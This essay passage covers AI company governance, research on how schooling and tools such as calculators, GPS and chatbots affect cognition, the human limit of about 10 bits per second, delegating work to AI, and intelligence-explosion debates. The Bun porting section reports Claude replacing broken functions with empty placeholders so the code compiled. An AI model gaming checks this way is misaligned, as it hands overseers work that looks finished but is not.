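Critics have also objected to the secrecy around Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter, as of early October 2026, that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust's rules were still undisclosed four days before the filing.

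Funders may have influence that does not depend on votes. Zinner reports that after the listing Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, in shares that carry no general vote. But suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to pressure the company. Still, with bills this large, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep its revenue growing, whoever elects its directors.

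Anthropic has also planned for the time after its founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups serving overlapping three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. According to the filing, such arrangements are meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

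Barnes refused to allow that flexibility, and it helped the Carlsberg Foundation last. But it also brings the difficulty Henry Ford II complained about. At Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The company's stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, which is general enough that people who disagree completely about how fast to build AI could all claim to be following it.

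## Schooling, calculators and chatbots: effects on the user's mind, 1800 to 2026

Over the last two centuries, companies and laboratories needed people who could read, calculate and follow written instructions, and mass schooling supplied them. In 1820 only about one adult in eight worldwide could read. England made school compulsory in 1880, at first only up to the age of ten, and Britain raised the leaving age in steps until it reached 16 in 1972. People also acquired tools that do part of their thinking for them, from pocket calculators to chatbots. Schooling and tools can change a person's brain, skills and test scores by very different amounts, so the three are best measured separately.

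### What a year of school adds

Children who do well on tests tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling exaggerates how much school raises test scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies that had some way of accounting for this.

| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | Gain per extra year, in IQ points | Average age when tested |
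|---|---|---|
| Compared people who had the same score when young but left education at different ages | 1.2 | 63 |
| Compared people before and after a law made pupils stay longer | 2.1 | 48 |
| Compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The largest figure comes from children who took the tests while still at school, often in subjects they had just studied. They gained 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood. The studies of school-leaving laws are a better guide to lasting effects. Their estimates did not shrink with age, even among people tested at about 70.

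The smallest figure may still be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that studies of higher education have not allowed enough for measurement error in the early tests. If two teenagers both score 105 and only one goes to university, that one probably had the higher ability all along and scored below it on the early test, so some of the later gap between them existed before university.

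Schooling may also raise test scores without making people better at thinking in general. It teaches facts, strategies and test-taking skills, as *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared 1,091 people's scores at ages 11 and 70. The results fitted better with a model in which education improved particular skills than with one in which it improved a general ability underlying them all.

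### Why brain scans may show nothing

Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, found no lasting change in brain structure from an extra year of school, although one might be expected if that year raises test scores for decades. They used the 1972 rise in the British school leaving age from 15 to 16, which applied to people born from 1 September 1957 onwards. People born a few weeks earlier could still leave at 15 but were otherwise much the same.

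Judd and Kievit had brain scans of more than 30,000 people, taken about 46 years after the change, and focused on those born within two or three years of the cutoff. They found no jump at the cutoff in the brain's volume, its surface area, the thickness of its cortex or the condition of its white matter, and none in any of the 66 regions of cortex they checked separately.

People with more education had a larger cortical surface in the same data, but school may not be the cause. *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, which covers 33 countries, found that education was more closely related to the space inside the skull than to memory-related brain regions. That space reaches its full size in childhood, so a later degree cannot have enlarged it.

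School can raise test scores while the brain looks the same on an ordinary scan. A lasting skill must leave some physical trace, but the trace could be a change in the connections between cells, which such a scan cannot show. Judd and Kievit suggest that the cortex may expand during learning and return to its old size within months, with finer changes remaining. That would fit the scans of new readers, which mostly showed changes in how the brain responded.

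Statistically, the study could also easily have missed an effect on brain structure as small as the effect on test scores. Most pupils already stayed until 16, so the law gave only about 10% of the people in the sample an extra year. With roughly 2,500 people on each side of the cutoff, the smallest statistically significant difference in averages is about 0.055 standard deviations. If a tenth of the younger group caused the whole difference, they must have changed by an average of about 0.55 standard deviations, whereas a gain of two IQ points is only 0.13. The study does make a large effect on brain structure unlikely.

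### The rise in test scores

Test publishers reset the average IQ to 100 whenever they update a test, which for a long time hid that each generation was scoring higher than the last. The political scientist James Flynn documented this rise, now called the *Flynn effect*, in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) estimates it at 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, using data on almost four million people in 31 countries. That is nearly 30 points in a century, while genetic change over the last ten thousand years might amount to three or four points.

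IQ scores rose by 4.1 points a decade on *fluid* tests, which ask people to reason about unfamiliar puzzles, and by 2.1 on *crystallised* tests of knowledge such as vocabulary. This is surprising if school was the main cause, because schools teach words and facts more than puzzles. Pietschnig and Voracek considered schooling among many possible causes.

| Proposed cause | In its favour | Difficulty |
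|---|---|---|
| More and better schooling | School raises scores, and adults gained more than children | Infants gained too, and knowledge tests rose least |
| Computers, television and other technology | Picture puzzles rose a great deal | Gains were fastest before 1940, and rural Kenya gained quickly with little technology |
| Less exposure to lead | May explain 4 or 5 points in the United States since the 1970s | Much of the rise came earlier |
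| More guessing on multiple-choice tests | People now guess more often | Gains remain after correcting for guessing |
| Fewer marriages between relatives | Greater genetic variety may raise scores | Could add at most about 3 points in 50 years |

Their preferred explanation is that people in safer and healthier conditions grow up and have children more slowly, and put more into their development. This explanation is hard to test because it is broad enough to fit most of the data. Schooling probably explains a good part of the rise. If average schooling grew by six years and each year added two points, it would account for 12 of the 30 points, although nobody has rigorously tested whether the gains from successive years add up.

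Flynn thought people had mostly acquired new habits of thought. He said that someone in 1900, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might answer that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the test's correct answer is that both are mammals. Luria's villagers reasoned much like Flynn's imagined person from 1900. An average person in 1900 would have scored about 70 by modern standards. If Flynn is right, that low score reflects little practice at sorting the world into abstract categories rather than intellectual disability.

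### Falling scores in Norway

Norway has tested nearly all its young men for military service since the 1950s. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, describes research with Ole Rogeberg on men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose up to the 1975 birth cohort and then fell.

Some researchers had blamed genes for the fall in scores, suggesting that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Parents do not pass on better genes to a son born in 1974 than to one born in 1980, so a genetic decline would appear between families but not within them. After they allowed for birth order and missing scores, the trend between brothers matched the trend between families. Something in the environment must have caused both the rise and the fall, but they could not tell what it was from their data.

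The Norwegian army has used the same test since 1954, which helps narrow down the cause of the rise and later fall in scores. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise came mostly from puzzles with shapes, and the fall mostly from vocabulary and arithmetic. They found no matching change in general ability. Rogeberg told Science Norway, for *Our IQ is steadily declining*, that young men who grew up with calculators may have less practice with pen and paper, and that some of the test's words were more common in the 1950s. He stressed that he was speculating.

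In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally became better at pen-and-paper arithmetic. The exception was pupils of about nine or ten, whose basic skills suffered from sustained use. The age at which someone gets a tool may therefore matter a good deal, because older pupils had already learned to do the arithmetic themselves.

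### Maps, facts and memory

London taxi drivers must memorise about 25,000 streets to get a licence, which usually takes three or four years. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* describes an early comparison in which the rear part of the hippocampus was larger in drivers than in other people, and the front part was smaller. Both differences were greater in those who had driven for longer.

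In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 trainee taxi drivers to test whether training changes the hippocampus or people with an unusual hippocampus are simply more likely to become taxi drivers. The rear hippocampus grew in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who never trained. Learning can therefore change the brain enough to show up on a scan. These trainees had spent years on a single demanding skill, and the researchers scanned them soon afterwards, whereas Judd and Kievit looked for the effects of one ordinary school year almost half a century later.

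The skill also seems to have a drawback. Qualified London taxi drivers judged distances between the city's landmarks better than other people but were worse at learning new pairs of words, according to *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*.

Satellite navigation makes most of this learning unnecessary. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those with more lifetime GPS use were worse at finding their way without it. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS most. Thirteen people are far too few to settle whether GPS harms spatial memory, and people may also use GPS more because their sense of direction is getting worse. The effect may also depend on whether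 drivers follow every instruction or only check a route, and Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, note that there is little research on this.

A similar worry about search engines became known as the *Google effect*. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type 40 trivial facts into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the facts remembered fewer than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, people took longer to name the colour in which words such as "Google" were printed after failing to answer hard questions, as if they were already thinking of looking up the answer.

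In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the one with coloured words, but did not find the coloured-word effect again. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm did replicate the result about saved facts in 2021, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save their work. It seems sensible to remember less of what one can reliably look up. Clark and Chalmers also made trust a condition for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind.

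Using everyday technology over a lifetime does not seem to harm the mind. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults with an average age of 69. People who used digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of non-users. If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 9.5% of users would be. The link remained after adjustment for income, health and education. But people in the early stages of dementia often give up computers because they find them confusing, so some of the link may come from impairment reducing technology use.

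### Writing and learning with a chatbot

A chatbot can do much more of a task than a calculator can, including the parts that a teacher sets as practice. The best-known experiment on this, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people writing essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links between brain regions and had the weakest sense that the essays were their own. In the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write unaided and still showed weaker links.

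In a comment on the essay experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimated that it needed about 159 people. They found that the paper reporting it contradicted itself about which group quoted their own essays better in the last session. They also noted that the search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on any tool builds up a "cognitive debt". People naturally struggle to quote sentences they did not compose. The experiment shows that people do less mental work when a chatbot writes for them, but it gives little evidence on whether they lose any ability.

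Trials that test people after taking the AI away are more informative. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that teachers had designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks by 48% and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the group with only books and notes, though they did not think they had learned less. Pupils who had used the version that gave hints did about as well as the group with only books and notes.

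Adults can show a similar effect within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed the AI without warning before the last three. In their first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, against 74% for those who never had it, and skipped more of them. However, the researchers had dropped anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 667 recruits, they screened people before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

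How people said they had used the AI made a larger difference.

| Group in the second experiment | Share of final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 89% |
| Never had AI | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did much better than those who never had it, which suggests that they were more able or more motivated to begin with. The table therefore can't prove that asking for hints is harmless. A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same weakness because participants chose whether to ask for AI help. Those who asked later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

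In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with the assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it about 67%. Outside the laboratory, a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring program, summarised in *PAUSE* (2026), found that once ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems a chatbot could solve and later remembered less in supervised tests.

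*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the short trials do not establish lasting loss of skill. Most of them measure failure to learn, which is slightly different. Their results also differ. Karny and colleagues (2024), in an experiment summarised in the same paper, found that AI help improved people's performance while they had it, and detected neither a loss nor a gain in skill afterwards. The kind of explanation an AI gives may also matter. In a task about recommending exercises, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found that people did better on their own when the AI had explained how its choice differed from the one they would probably have made than when it had only justified its own choice.

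Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is scarcer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics were doing many more colonoscopies by the later period, so tired or hurried doctors could explain some of the fall. If AI caused the fall, experts can lose part of a practised skill within a few months.

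### What tools take away

The Turkish pupils who had the ordinary chatbot got more sums right than pupils without one, but fewer once it was taken away. A tool can therefore increase what people can do with it while reducing what they can do without it. A Norwegian conscript may do worse at pen-and-paper arithmetic than his uncle did, but with his phone he can calculate faster than anyone the army tested in 1954.

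People can lose a skill without changing what they want. A driver who can no longer find the way home without GPS still wants to get home, and nothing in the colonoscopy results suggests that the doctors cared less about finding cancer. But none of these experiments measured people's goals, and Liu and colleagues' participants sometimes gave up sooner, so a tool may reduce how much effort people are willing to make. Chatbots, unlike calculators, can also directly influence what their users want. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace.

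Skills also let people check whether a tool is doing what they want. A doctor who can find growths unaided will notice when the software misses one, and a programmer who understands a library can spot a bad suggestion. Without the skill, they have to trust the tool and its supplier. They may have the same goals as before but be less able to tell whether the tool is meeting them.

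## Computers since 1945 and the slowness of conscious thought

The first people to propose amplifying thought with computers expected the user to stay in charge. Machines would search and calculate, while a person chose the questions and judged the answers. Computers have since become far more powerful, but people still make deliberate choices at about the speed they did in 1945. Because of this gap, people have handed whole tasks to machines, which makes the results harder to check.

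### Plans to extend the mind

Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, argued in a July 1945 *Atlantic* article, "As We May Think", that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could find and use. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, for example, had gone unnoticed for a generation because it did not reach the few people who could have built on it. Bush imagined a desk called the *memex*, which would hold its owner's books and letters on microfilm. The owner could link any two items, follow the same trail of links years later, or give a copy of the trail to a friend. Nobody built the memex, but it would have been a much better version of Otto's notebook.

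The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted machines to help with the thinking too. In 1957 he recorded what he did during working hours, and *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) reports that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable. He studied only himself, and hoped he was not typical.

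Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, "at least in the early years", and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, and thought the partnership might last ten years or 500.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person's ability as the joint product of tools, language, methods and training. To show how much depends on a simple tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed himself writing with it. If all pencils had been that clumsy, he argued, people would have kept fewer records, and commerce and government would have developed differently.

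Engelbart recommended that researchers start by building tools for their own work, such as programming, and use each improvement to make the next one sooner. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and two people editing one text from different places. Robin Hanson later discussed Engelbart's plan in a debate about AI.

### The falling cost of computation

Nordhaus (2007), who also estimated the price of light, found in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computing performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. Even the smaller figure is millions of times larger than the gain in light.

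Nearly all of this came after about 1940. *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of the study, estimated that computing power grew perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, then by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. At that rate it doubles every 19 months and grows about 400 billion-fold in 61 years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling fast, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

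### Ten bits per second

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can pick out one item from about a million. *Throughput* is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person turns information into chosen actions.

Psychologists began measuring how fast people process information soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. In 1952 William Hick found that people's reaction time rose by a constant amount whenever he doubled the number of options (Lam and Zénon, 2021, *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*). Each doubling adds one bit of information to the choice, so his subjects seemed to process information at a constant rate.

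Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such measurements from almost a century of research and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for instance, manages 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A random choice among 26 letters and a space would carry about 4.8 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the text.

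Slow fingers do not seem to be the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long memorising the cube as turning it.

| Activity | Bits per second |
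|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The measurements, all from Zheng and Meister, differ about tenfold from lowest to highest, so "10 bits per second" is a rough order of magnitude. The senses gather data far faster. One light-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million of them, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain therefore discards all but about one part in a hundred million before a person acts.

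Nobody has a good explanation for such a large ratio. Much of it arises because the senses process many things in parallel, whereas people seem to think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first nervous systems evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time. That would explain where the limit came from, but not which features of the brain cause it today.

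### Disputes about the figure

The most obvious problem for a limit of 10 bits per second is the estimate that speech carries 39. Christophe Coupé and his colleagues calculated that figure in 2019 from how surprising each syllable is to someone who knows only the one before it. But listeners also know the topic and the sentence so far. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word is in context, and found that conversational English carries about 13 bits per second. The true figure is lower if people predict one another's words better than the model does.

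*What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) describes 39 bits per second as a rate for the sounds of speech and 13 as a rate for its words. The lower figure is the better guide to how fast one person can tell another something new, but it is an average, and Bergey and DeDeo stress that some seconds of talk carry much more.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious control of movement would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski made the same objection in a published reply in 2025. For example, people keep their balance on rough ground by making constant small corrections they never consciously choose.

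Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimated that movement takes about 465 bits per second to describe, based on 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. This must overestimate how much the brain decides, because joints move smoothly and in coordination, so one position largely predicts the next. Sauerbrei accepted that the case for conscious tasks being slow was "pretty airtight", and those are the tasks that matter when someone tells a machine what to do.

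In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains how both rates can be right. A skilled cuber decides which face to turn only a few times a second, and leaves the grip and finger movements to practised habits, the spinal cord and the sense of touch. People already delegate most of the work of moving in this way. Jiang adds that a faster stream of thought might exist inside the brain without reaching the body, and that nobody has measured whether it does.

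### What a brain implant could add

Elon Musk has said he founded Neuralink to solve a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, which he could match with a telephone. They think people overestimate the richness of their inner lives because a person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, and mistakes this for thinking all of them at once.

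Implants have so far stayed within that limit. In 2021, a paralysed man wrote 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, using an implant that reads intended handwriting. In 2023, an implant that decodes attempted speech reached 62 words a minute, about 5 bits per second, but it got about a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had reached 8 bits per second in a game that involved moving a cursor to targets.

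Devices that sit outside the skull do worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a headset reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

These devices can transform life for someone who cannot move or speak. For everyone else, more electrodes might improve accuracy without adding much speed. Jiang points out that an implant could detect words a person has considered and rejected, so the user must still confirm which ones to send, and confirming is a slow, deliberate choice.

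### How much a person can hand over

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a task that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a share *h* of the original working time needs a person, and a machine does the rest *k* times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

| Share that needs a person | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Machine infinitely fast |
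|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The top row is Licklider's case. If a computer had done all his clerical work instantly, he would have worked less than seven times as fast. Once machines are fast, reducing the person's share of the work saves more time than making the machines faster.

A second limit is how much a person can specify. At 10 bits per second, a person working for eight hours can give 288,000 bits of instructions, or 36 kilobytes. That is about 58,000 words of English, typed without a pause. A photograph on a phone is often fifty times as large.

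Delegation gets around both limits, because the person receiving an instruction supplies whatever it leaves out. Jiang notes that a few words are enough between people who share a language and a situation. "Book the usual hotel" works only if the assistant knows which hotel and when. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that paralysed people who can speak could control a robot arm with short spoken commands, without surgery, if the arm could predict what they probably want.

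The less an instruction specifies, the more the result depends on the judgment of whoever carries it out. This is the principal-agent problem again, made harder because a machine may produce work faster than anyone can inspect it.

### Porting Bun

A software project from 2026 shows how much work people can delegate to AI. Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a programming language called Zig, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many such errors because its compiler rejects code that contains them. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought translating it by hand would take three engineers a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes completing the translation in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude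 Fable 5.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. At 10 bits per second, three hours of instructions carry at most about 13 kilobytes. The old code and Claude's knowledge of both languages supplied nearly everything else.

After a trial on three files, Sumner ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code and two others checked it for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At its peak this system wrote 1,300 lines a minute, over 20 times as fast as a person reading one line per second.

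Early on, copies of Claude kept undoing one another's changes until Sumner restricted the commands they could use. When he asked for every component to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Sumner mostly responded to such problems by changing the instructions instead of correcting the code himself, so each correction applied to thousands of files.

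Sumner could check the result with Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language and so could run on both the old version and the new one. On one system there were more than 60,000 tests, containing about 1.4 million checks, and Sumner merged the new code only after all the tests passed on every system. The port still introduced 19 known errors, which his team later fixed. In one, a command that ran in every version of the Zig program was missing from the released version of the Rust program. The version that developers used for testing still worked, which hid the mistake.

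The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The estimate of three engineers for a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version works, and Anthropic has used it in its own coding product since June. If the estimate is right, the port went about 33 times faster than it would have by hand. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if no more than about 3% of the original work had to be done at human speed.

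Translation suits this approach unusually well because the old program already specified what the new one should do. Someone designing a new product has to decide what counts as correct before any tests can be written.

Power that comes from a machine can also disappear quickly. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz writes that when he met Sumner in San Francisco soon afterwards, Fable was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls.

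### When the person stops adding anything

The best-known early evidence on teams of people and machines comes from chess. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of players and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

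This advantage did not last. Chess programs improved until a player who overruled one was usually making a mistake. Players in top correspondence events are still allowed to use computers, and nearly all their games now end in draws. A skilled player can still choose which lines a program should study, but this rarely helps much.

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams did relatively well at creating things such as text and images, but few of the experiments covered such tasks.

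Those experiments mostly used AI systems older than today's chatbots. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, also published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with their usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had written its prompt carefully, so the doctors may have scored lower because their own prompts were worse, but they also seem to have given GPT-4's answers too little weight.

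Checking takes time as well. The research group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the AI had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and reading the others was wasted effort. Tools have improved a great deal since, and METR's 2026 follow-up suggested a speed-up.

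A person who reviews a machine's answers can go from improving the results to making them worse without becoming any less skilled. Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of the machine's mistakes but also wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers.

| Machine alone | Mistakes corrected, per 100 answers | Correct answers spoiled, per 100 | Machine with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 88% |
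| 90% | 6 | 4.5 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 3 | 4.75 | 93.25% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 4.95 | 94.65% |

The reviewer stops improving the results when the machine is right about 92% of the time. Above that accuracy, the reviewer introduces more mistakes than they correct. A reviewer who intervened only when very sure would remain useful at higher levels of machine accuracy, and so would one whose mistakes differed from the machine's. One who had lost the skill through lack of practice would stop being useful at a lower level.

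The model assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are right. In much work, a person also decides what the work is for, and a machine that makes no factual mistakes can still do something its user did not want. Sumner had not said that the functions needed to keep working, because any engineer on his team would have assumed it. In 36 kilobytes a day, a person can explain a good deal about their aims, but the machine has to guess the rest. A user who delegates more work each day leaves more for the machine to guess.

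## The human precedent in arguments about AI, 1965 to 2026

People might let machines design better machines. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

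Much of the argument since then has been about human history. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that if ordinary brains could take people from stone tools to the Moon, a machine that can improve its own mind should go much faster. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, thinks the same history shows that problem-solving power lies mostly in civilisation, which a single clever machine could not outpace.

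### How fast can improvement feed on itself?

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which a system's gains in ability help to produce further gains. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term both for cases where people still do almost all the work and for cases where AI does all of it. Such a process can be slow. A computer scientist writing for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, compared it with chess, where each increase in computing power adds less skill than the last.

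Suppose intelligence is a single number, *I*, and how fast a machine improves depends on how intelligent it already is. The table shows the level each machine reaches from a starting value of 2.

| Rate of improvement | Intelligence after 10 units of time |
|---|---|
| log₂ *I* | about 39 |
| *I* | about 44,000 |
| *I*² | infinite after half a unit |

The top row has the diminishing returns that CITP's writer thought very plausible for machine design, and growth there is barely faster than a straight line. Good assumed one of the other rows when he wrote "unquestionably". All three machines improve themselves, so knowing that a system can do so tells us little about how fast it will improve. The dispute is about which row resembles AI research, and human history is one of the few sources of evidence.

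### Engelbart as a test case

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). The book starts with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this might work. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy much.

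The closest real example Hanson knew was Engelbart's laboratory, which was years ahead of others in using its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better.

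Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team controlled too little of what it depended on. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart could improve his software, but he bought his hardware from other companies and could not redesign his colleagues' brains. A group that made everything it needed, including its own researchers, would keep the whole benefit of each improvement and could apply it to the next.

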